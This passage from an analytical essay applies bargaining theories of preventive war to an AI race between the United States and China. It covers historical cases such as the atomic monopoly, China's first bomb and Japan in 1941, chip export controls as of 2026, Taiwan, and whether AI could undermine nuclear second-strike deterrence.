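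Researchers have trouble testing these ideas because a preventive war depends on what leaders expected, and most data record only what happened. If a state attacks to stop a shift and succeeds, the shift never appears in the data. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson try to solve this problem by building a statistical model that forecasts states' future power and using the forecasts to represent leaders' expectations. When one state's expected chance of winning a future war against another rose, the other became more likely to start a war against it, as the theory predicts.

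The size of the effect matters more for judging AI. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, tests a simpler version on pairs of countries between 1816 and 2010, using only pairs that were close to each other or contained a major power. It calculates how much each pair's relative military capability changed over the following year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checks whether a militarised dispute was more likely to begin before a larger change. The analysis allows for how long the two countries had been at peace.

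A larger coming shift made a dispute more likely, by a statistically significant amount, but the chapter concludes that the practical difference was negligible. Large shifts are rare in these data. The average shift is 0.08 and the median is 0.05, roughly the shift that occurs when one country's capability grows by 5% and the other's stays the same.

This weak result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. If two equally strong countries' chances of winning simply followed their relative capability, a 5% change in relative capability would move those chances by only about 1.2 percentage points, well below the largest shift that a deal can survive in the base example. Most of the shifts in the data should therefore have had no effect, and the few large ones would barely change the average. The test also counts disputes that never became wars, and it ignores which side started them. But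 this defense implies that two centuries of data contain few examples of the shifts the theory is meant to explain.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researcher sets the size of the shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising power made an offer, and the declining power could accept it or fight. The rising power's odds of winning a fight improved between the stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. This suggests that people follow the basic logic when they know the odds, but a government considering an attack on an AI project would not know them.

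The speed and size of a shift probably don't fully explain whether it leads to war, either. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compares 12 shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy matters most. In this account, war is likely if the declining state plans to win quickly by manoeuvre, and the shift passes peacefully if that state expects a long war of attrition. Twelve cases can't establish much, but the argument fits the bargaining model, because a state with no quick way to win has a lower war value to begin with.

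Powell doubts that sufficiently large shifts are common, because states can usually offset part of a rival's growth by spending more on their own armed forces. He finds the strongest statistical support in American state politics, where a party that expects to lose the legislature may give the governor a veto over individual budget items to protect its policies. A few seats can change who controls a legislature, so power there does shift suddenly. It is much less clear what would cause such a shift between countries, and Powell leaves open how important the mechanism is.

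### Gradual diffusion and rapid self-improvement

AI might be the missing cause, depending on how it develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. Even a large advance would often take years to produce an advantage, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the resulting products. In the example, this would be a decline of a few points a year, with no single date worth fighting over. The side behind could also adopt the same techniques while its rival was still putting them to use.

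Rapid self-improvement would be much more dangerous. If AI systems took over most of the work of improving AI, each advance could speed up the next, and a lead of a few months might grow into one of many years. A 20-point shift that would otherwise take a decade might then take a year. The lead might also become permanent, because the follower would keep falling further behind as it tried to catch up. In *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark draws the same contrast from RAND's work on preventive attack. He notes that slow diffusion would give states time to catch up, and that the risk of attack is highest if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

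Leaders would have to see such a change coming. Bas and Coe argue that when nobody knows what the next important technology will be, states reasonably expect it to have modest effects, as most new technologies do, and so have little reason to fight over it. The risk of war grows when both sides know what is coming and expect it to heavily favour one of them. AGI falls in between, because governments have heard a great deal about it but have never seen it shift a military balance, as Israel and Egypt had seen nuclear weapons do before 1967.

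Mazarr writes that neither government so far seems to expect a sudden and decisive shift. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, while American officials assume that the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Burdette and Demelash judge the absolute probability of a preventive war over AGI to be low.

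But the present calm is only weak evidence for the gradual view. A state that expected a decisive shift in several years would also do nothing now if it thought it could still act later. The US government, for example, was calm in 1947. Better evidence would come from how each government acted as it came to believe that rapid self-improvement was near, or that its chance to interfere was running out.

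Mazarr's point about factories also means that the danger might not end with a breakthrough. A laboratory could have a system capable of designing decisive weapons months or years before anyone had built them, and until then its rival could still attack. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem before its first nuclear test in 1949. According to Bas and Coe, it delayed the test until it had enough material for more bombs, because revealing the weapon before it could use it would have left it vulnerable. A state with a breakthrough in AI would have the same reason to keep it secret until it had turned the system into usable military power.

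## Which side has the motive: the follower, the fading leader or the state being weakened

A state that expects its rival to weaken has a reason to wait, and the rival has a reason to attack. Reversing the base example shows why. Suppose the stronger side has a 0.60 chance of winning a war today and its rival has a 0.40 chance, which will fall to 0.20 next year and stay there. War still lowers each side's payoff by 0.10 a year, and a payoff next year is still worth 0.9 of the same payoff now.

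A war today is worth 5.0 to the stronger side. A war next year, when its chance of winning will be 0.80, is worth 6.3 in today's terms, even if it gets nothing in the meantime, so it prefers to wait. Its rival would get 3.0 from a war today. Peace would give the rival at most 1.9, if it received the whole good this year and then 0.10 a year. The rival therefore attacks, even though it will probably lose.

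The rival's weakness makes it slightly more patient than a strong state in the same position. War would bring it only 0.30 a year, so it gains more from holding the whole good for a year, and it can accept a fall of about 7.8 percentage points in its chance of winning, compared with 5.6 for the strong state. It is also easier to deter, because a war cost of 0.30 a year is enough to remove its motive to attack, however far its chance of winning will fall. A state with a 0.60 chance of winning would need to face a cost of 0.50.

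The stronger side could prevent the war by leaving its rival enough of the later gains from peace. If the rival got all of those gains, peace would be worth up to 3.7 to it, compared with 3.0 from fighting. An even split would make peace worth 2.8, which is not quite enough.

Either the leader or the follower in AI can be the declining state, and the roles may change as the technology develops. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and both have it. The follower has most to fear when its rival is on the cusp. The leader gains a motive once it alone has AGI and expects to lose that monopoly. CNAS warns that the phases may blur, because AGI might not arrive at one observable moment.

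### A follower that fears a breakthrough

Katzke and Futerman argue that a follower might risk war if it believed that superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The follower might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity. Americans have also given their rivals reason for fear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and turn it into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

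In this argument, the leader is safe from attack only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. But the case for racing assumes that governments understand the stakes, and a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. Rivals who think they can win must be close behind, so the leader might lose. The leader therefore can't count on being both safe from attack and sure of victory.

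In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, which makes preventive war less likely. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might take a similar risk if its rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

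Even a government that takes the idea seriously may be unsure of the threat. Patell and Guest write that an adversary of the United States might doubt that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is about to obtain one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary gave the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance assuming the previous ones were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance of the United States using AI to threaten its survival.

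In the reversed example, the follower has a 0.40 chance of winning a war today and would lose all its bargaining power if the disaster happened next year. If the leader hands over the whole good this year, the follower will wait as long as the chance of disaster is below about 26%. If the follower gets only its usual 0.40 of the good, the limit is about 4%. A follower facing a one-in-eight risk would therefore wait if it received generous terms, but not if it received nothing extra. Preventing an attack doesn't require complete reassurance, but the follower does need either some reassurance or some compensation.

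In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers preventive action more likely. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone, and a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Together these imply a 42% chance that China both sees the threat and acts on it. That seems far above Burdette and Demelash's low estimate for preventive war, but Delaney also counts cyberattacks and covert sabotage, most of which need not lead to war.

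Delaney adds that the United States might leave China alone even if it could defeat it. A confrontation could divert resources from explosive economic growth, sacrifice trade and, if a few Chinese missiles survived, put American cities at risk. He also points out that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no realistic way to compete in AI. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not help a third state in that position.

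### A follower content to copy

A follower that expects to catch up has much less reason to attack. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be happy to let Americans reach AGI first because they believe China would be better at using it. They would then want American research to continue so they could steal the results, and sabotage would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

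The American think tank CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It also advises simulating a crisis to work out when and how Washington might try to halt a Chinese project. A government may therefore keep both options, copying a rival's AI or halting its project, open until late in the race.

Copying helps the follower only if it can use what it copies. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has far less compute to run them on. A stolen model running on a tenth of the chips can do much less research. The leader can also make copying harder by securing its models, policing distillation and restricting chip sales. These measures protect its lead but also give the follower less reason to wait.

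The follower's preference for war also depends on how long it will lag. Suppose its chance of winning drops from 0.40 to 0.20 but will return to 0.40 when it catches up. If the leader hands over the whole good this year, the follower prefers peace even if it will be behind for four years, but prefers war if it will be behind for five. If it gets only 0.40 of the good this year, even a one-year lag is slightly too long for it to prefer peace.

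This calculation assumes that the leader will let the follower catch up. In the last year of its lead, the leader has a 0.80 chance of winning a war and expects that chance to fall back to 0.60. War is worth 7.0 to the leader, while peace is worth at most 5.5 if the follower will bargain hard later. The leader may therefore attack just before the follower catches up, and a follower that foresees this has less reason to be patient.

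### A leader about to lose its monopoly

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which preventive pressures could lead to war over AGI. They concluded that war was unlikely, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions. Patell and Guest place this view at the low end of expert opinion on the risk of preventive conflict, and the proponents of MAIM at the high end.

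The overall estimate is low because an attacker would need to hold many beliefs at once. Passages that Clark quotes from the RAND work describe a government that expects a large shift in power, fears that a hostile rival will exploit its weakness, and thinks using force would do it more good than harm. The government must also believe that it can avoid escalation to a general war, which could destroy it as surely as the rival's AGI. According to the RAND researchers, a government might think conflict is inevitable because it fears either armed attack or excessive demands from a stronger rival. This fits Fearon's point that a declining state can fear the terms of a future peace.

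A monopolist's greater likelihood of attacking is harder to explain, because a leader that loses a monopoly usually loses less than a follower that fails to prevent one. The leader returns to something like parity, while the follower might become unable to resist any demand. But the leader would know what AGI could do, having built it, while the follower would be acting on a forecast. The monopoly might also give the leader better cyberweapons and intelligence, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and perhaps reduce the leader's losses. In the model's terms, the leader has the higher war value even though the follower may have more at stake.

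A leader with such capabilities might also have less need to use force, because it could keep its rival behind through export controls, stronger security and faster research. The risk of force is greatest if those methods stop working while the leader can still attack.

### The atomic monopoly

The closest precedent is the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg describes how American officials expected their nuclear advantage to shrink, and how seriously some considered fighting before it was gone. Much of this debate took place after the first Soviet test, when the United States still had far more bombs and better means of delivering them.

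Some American officials discussed preventive war in public. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. A few days later, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week. In 1953, Eisenhower asked privately whether duty to future generations might require the United States to begin a war at the most favourable moment. By the end of 1954, his administration's basic security policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

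The early American nuclear monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and around 50 a year later. In 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

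While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it lacked the means to exploit it fully. By the early 1950s it could have done far more damage, but the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could have used them on America's allies. Officials also had moral and political objections, and NSC 68, the 1950 review behind the American military build-up, rejected an unprovoked attack partly on those grounds. Bas and Coe's explanation, that leaders thought the Soviet Union was still several years from a bomb, covers only the period before 1949.

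An AGI monopoly might not face the same delay. If the first system could quickly design effective cyberweapons, its owner could use the advantage while it lasted. But if the owner had to build new missile defences or fleets of drones before it could act, the rival would have time to catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

### China's first bomb

The United States faced a different version of this choice in 1963 and 1964. It no longer had a nuclear monopoly, but it wanted to stop China from acquiring nuclear weapons. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, reconstruct the deliberations from declassified records. President Kennedy took the danger very seriously, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed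 no interest. US officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage, including raids by forces from Taiwan.

In April 1964, Robert Johnson of the State Department's planning staff concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify actions that carried high military risks or would do great political damage. China would have a small force that it could hardly use without inviting its own destruction. An attack on the known facilities would only delay the program, and there might be others that American intelligence had not found.

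On 15 September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. They left open the possibility of striking China's nuclear facilities if the two countries went to war for another reason. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The four variables from Burdette and Demelash explain this decision fairly well. Officials expected a modest shift in power, a temporary benefit from striking, and serious risks in Asia, and they did not think war with China was inevitable. The outcome is reassuring about leaders who fear a rival's progress but still expect to be safe afterwards, though it is weaker evidence about leaders who expect to lose everything. The decision also shows how a war over Taiwan could expose AI facilities to attack, because a strike that seems too extreme in peacetime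 may look acceptable once fighting has begun.

### Japan under the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 is the closest match to the reversed example, because its rival, the United States, was making it weaker. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets. American officials then refused to release the money Japan needed to pay for oil, which turned the freeze into an embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps. Japan had bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and its reserves would last roughly two years, or less in a major war.

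Japan was falling behind at sea too. In 1940, Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70%. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, compared Japan to a patient who would slowly die without a dangerous operation.

Japan's leaders planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, establish a defensive line in the Pacific and make the territory so hard to retake that the United States, which they did not expect to conquer, would settle. The peace on offer would have required them to give up their gains in Indochina and China, which they believed would end Japan's status as a great power. As in the example, they chose a war they would probably lose rather than accept terms they expected to get worse.

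The oil embargo was only one cause of Japan's attack. Japan was already expanding by force, and its leaders had considered advancing into Southeast Asia before the embargo. Without it, they might have attacked later or concentrated on China. American leaders were also trying to restrain Japan while they prepared for war with Germany, and they had good reasons not to supply the Japanese army with oil. The case shows that economic pressure can lead a dangerous rival to act immediately on plans it might have delayed, but not that continued oil sales would have brought peace.

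### Chip controls as of late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, partly for preventive reasons. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critique of American policy, traces how concern shifted around 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular, including the possibility that China would reach AGI first.

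The Commerce Department tightened the controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Chinese companies could still rent computing power from foreign-owned data centres abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives such companies access to compute above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 is almost 400 times that threshold.

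The threshold covers linked data centres as well as single ones, so a customer can't avoid it by spreading work across several sites. It can also apply to chips a data centre already owns if the operator later starts using them to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters must check who owns those customers, and an operator's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. Operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

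The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the requirements reflect the risk that buyers will divert chips to China, and that recipients headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

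The rule also removes some controls. It formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide but which the government never enforced. Holland & Knight note that this removes a control on exporting the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced models. The government reviews applications under the new data-centre rule case by case, so officials can apply it more loosely or strictly without rewriting it.

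### Do the controls weaken China?

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but that a shortage of compute limits their ability to keep up. It says they have stayed close by exploiting gaps in the export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and so benefits from strict controls, but Epoch AI's low estimates of Huawei's chip output support the claim that compute is short.

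The evidence from the models is less clear. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models were still within months of the best American ones. This could mean that the controls have failed, that loopholes have offset them, or that the gap would have closed without them. The November rule offers a partial test. If rented chips have been important to Chinese laboratories and the government enforces the rule, the gap should widen during 2027.

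The controls also give Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise reject as inferior. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had added to this pressure by telling large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. A government that expected AI to decide the competition within a year or two would probably have taken every chip it could get. The regulator's order fits a policy of accepting slower progress now in return for independence later.

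Substituting domestic chips could therefore make the controls less dangerous as well as less effective, because Chinese leaders have a reason to wait if they expect those chips to catch up. If they come to expect domestic production to remain a few per cent of Nvidia's, their choice is closer to the one in the reversed example. That means the controls would be most dangerous if they succeeded, especially if AI was about to become decisive.

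The example also suggests a limit to what the stronger side can gain by weakening its rival. If it left the rival's chance of winning a war at 0.40 and the two split the gains from peace evenly, the stronger side would get 6.0. Weakening the rival can raise this to 7.0 at most, because the rival will fight rather than accept less than the 3.0 it could get from a war today. The stronger side reaches that maximum by cutting the rival's chance to about 0.33, and further cuts add nothing. Below about 0.22, no compensation is enough to prevent a war, which leaves the stronger side with only 5.0. No government can measure these odds well enough to stop at the right point. If war would be destructive enough to deter the rival completely, as a nuclear war might be, the limit disappears and the stronger side can press harder.

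The comparison with Japan has limits too. The oil embargo threatened to leave Japan without fuel for the ships and aircraft it already had. Chip controls mostly slow the growth of Chinese computing power, and existing chips keep working for years. Japan could also hope to replace the oil by seizing oilfields, whereas a state that captured a chip factory would still need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run it.

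### The risk to Taiwan

Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Whether chip controls themselves increase that risk depends partly on what China would lose in such a war.

If China relied on Taiwanese chips, attacking Taiwan would cut off its own supply. Export controls weaken this restraint by reducing that supply in advance. For this reason, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that it would be safer to keep China dependent on Taiwan's factories. In the reversed example, if losing access to chips raises the rival's cost of war from 0.10 to 0.30 a year, the rival has no motive to attack even if its chance of winning will fall to zero. If controls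 have already taken those chips away, the cost drops back to 0.10, and a fall in its chance of winning from 0.40 to 0.20 is enough to cause a war.

China could also have a reason to disrupt chip production that it can't capture. If the United States depended on Taiwanese chip factories for its lead, a blockade or a few missiles could slow American AI far more than Chinese AI. A follower that wanted to halt a race it was losing might find this easier than attacking hundreds of data centres in the United States. The incentive will shrink as companies build more advanced factories elsewhere, though Chinese leaders who expected this might see a reason to act sooner.

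Supporters of controls can reply that selling China the chips for better targeting, drones and cyberattacks could make an invasion of Taiwan more attractive, because a better-equipped military would be more likely to win. A blockade would also deprive China of much of its foreign trade and many ordinary chips that the controls don't cover. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI race, and its leaders are likely to give more weight to the island's politics and the chance of a successful invasion than to chip supplies.

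Neither side has shown that its effect is larger. The argument that controls increase the risk is most convincing if leaders in Beijing think AI will decide the balance of power and that they are about to be locked out. If they see AI as one important industry among several, the loss of chips is a poor reason to start a war that could destroy much of their economy.

### Peaking powers

In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that the greatest danger comes from countries that have risen quickly and then slowed down, not from those still rising. Rapid growth gives such a state ambitions, armed forces and rivals. When growth slows, its leaders fear missing their chance and often tighten control at home and expand abroad. Beckley and Hal Brands apply the idea to China in *Danger Zone* (2022), pointing to the country's ageing population, slower growth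 and increasingly hostile neighbours. They treat Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as warnings.

Oriana Skylar Mastro and Derek Scissors reply in *China Hasn't Reached the Peak of Its Power* (2022) that China's military position is likely to keep improving, so its leaders can wait. A country can decline in one respect while rising in another, as when a slower economy still pays for a stronger navy. That criticism also applies to AI, where China lags badly in compute but only modestly in model capability.

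Many great powers have declined peacefully. *Graceful Decline?* (2011), by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank. The declining powers most often retrenched peacefully, cutting spending and commitments. These cases differ from Beckley's, because a state can lose rank without its rapid growth having just slowed. But they show that judging the danger from Germany and Japan alone would be misleading.

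How the theory applies to AI depends on what Chinese leaders believe about China's prospects. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of AI priorities but does not dominate Chinese thinking as it does in Silicon Valley. Leaders who expect to gain mostly from factories, robots and widespread use of AI may not see a shortage of the best chips as a sign that China's power has peaked.

Both governments could also each come to believe that theirs is the declining state, the Americans because of a strong new Chinese model and the Chinese because of the compute figures. Suppose the stronger side expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.60 to 0.55, and its rival expects its own to fall from 0.40 to 0.33. A deal could address either fear alone, because the stronger side would accept peace in return for 0.95 of the disputed good this year, and the rival would accept 0.93. But together they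 would need 1.88 when the whole good is worth 1, so no division would satisfy both.

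## Whether AI could shift power enough to justify a war between nuclear states

In the examples so far, a state with better AI has a better chance of winning a war. Between nuclear states, better AI may hardly change that chance, because a country that loses every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities. Whether AI could justify a preventive war between the United States and China therefore depends largely on whether it could take away a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

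A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage to the attacker. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe how states achieve this. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, but Americans have never been willing to allow them on their roads.

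North Korea shows how much security nuclear weapons can give a weak state. It has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it get North Korea to stop building its own.

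Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so the result depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on how strong it is. Rapid economic growth from AI would make a state stronger in a conventional war, but it would not make its leaders more willing to lose a city.

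### How AI might expose nuclear forces

Others think AI could end this protection. Rendall and colleagues cite several, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in 2025. These writers worry that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that fast autonomous weapons might knock out the command centres that would order a response.

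*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed technical case. To avoid nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy every silo, act before the other side could launch its missiles on warning, and intercept whatever survived. Its leaders would also have to overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that the physical tasks are possible but have always cost too much, and that AI could make them affordable by automating engineering work.

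The attacker could look for submarines with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to a depth of about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Both methods would detect submarines only occasionally, so underwater drones would have to track them. The attacker could also use the radar satellites to look for mobile launchers.

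Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack would be most feasible in peacetime, when most of a country's weapons sit in known places, such as silos, ports and garrisons, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and order a response. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make it easier for leaders to consider an attack.

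The attacker would still need missile defences against any missiles it failed to destroy, and today's defences are weak. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11 missiles and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all, assuming each interceptor succeeds or fails independently. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit instead.

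That many interceptors would be affordable only if they became much cheaper. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a rival can always overwhelm the defence by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the article predicts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold reduction would only bring the price of an interceptor down to that of a missile, and the defender would still have to deal with cheap decoys.

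Even a tenfold reduction in costs looks ambitious. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from production. Some may be possible, since an instrument that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

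### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

Fearon first replies that an attacker would need thousands of pieces of hardware and software to work as intended at once, and could never rehearse the attack against the real targets. If a rival has five submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all five is about 77%. Even with a 99% chance for each submarine, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that at least one escaped, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

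Better AI might improve those odds, but Fearon does not see how it could reliably estimate them. The estimates would have to come from simulations, and nobody has data from real disarming strikes to check them against. A leader might still wrongly believe a strike would work, which is a separate danger.

Finding hidden weapons requires sensor fusion, which means combining noisy data from many kinds of sensors into one reliable picture. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023; reviewed in Lin 2025) that doing this for a disarming strike may be impossible in practice, even with quantum computers, because the attacker would be missing too much information and have too many possibilities to consider.

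Winter-Levy thinks the problem is very hard but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. His caution seems right, because proofs that a problem is intractable often apply only to exact answers or to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. But the defender can make the case harder. If it has 20 mobile launchers and builds 180 convincing dummies, the attacker has to tell them apart or hit all 200.

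Many of these countermeasures need little technology. A defender can hang netting over roads, move its launchers at night or under cloud, and play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also act at random. If a general chooses between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict the choice, at least until the order goes out. Missiles that can change course in flight could do so at random to evade missile defences.

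An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most likely way for AI to threaten the systems that carry such orders, though he is very unsure how well these attacks would work. States can disconnect these systems from outside networks, as they largely do already, and use codes printed on paper. The attacker also can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the system only temporarily. Britain's submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country.

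A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, because nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, perhaps along with illegal drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. Some of these measures would preserve deterrence but would be dangerous. If rivals hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, accidents would be far more likely than they are now.

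Fearon has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not be the most urgent problem then. Rendall and colleagues object more generally that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They suggest that people asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does little to help a government decide whether to attack. As Fearon points out, if AI might be capable of anything, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including at home.

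### From a capable model to a working weapon

Fearon also assumes that a threatened state will usually have time to adapt. Winter-Levy says this depends on how fast progress in AI turns into a military advantage and how fast the threatened state responds. If the advantage comes first, the state is vulnerable until it catches up. This happened to some extent between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The United States never tracked them well enough to attempt a disarming strike.

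A disarming strike needs a great deal of equipment that nobody has built, whereas a model that can find software flaws is useful as soon as someone runs it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028. Winter-Levy says the country may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI can speed up the design of such systems, but people still have to test them, build factories, train crews and rewrite war plans. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for experiments, and estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years before it could disarm its rivals.

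The delay can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new Columbia-class missile submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the navy expects to use the class until late in the century. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster. At that rate, it would make 110 years of progress while one submarine was being built. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would only buy time for a state without a comparable AI industry.

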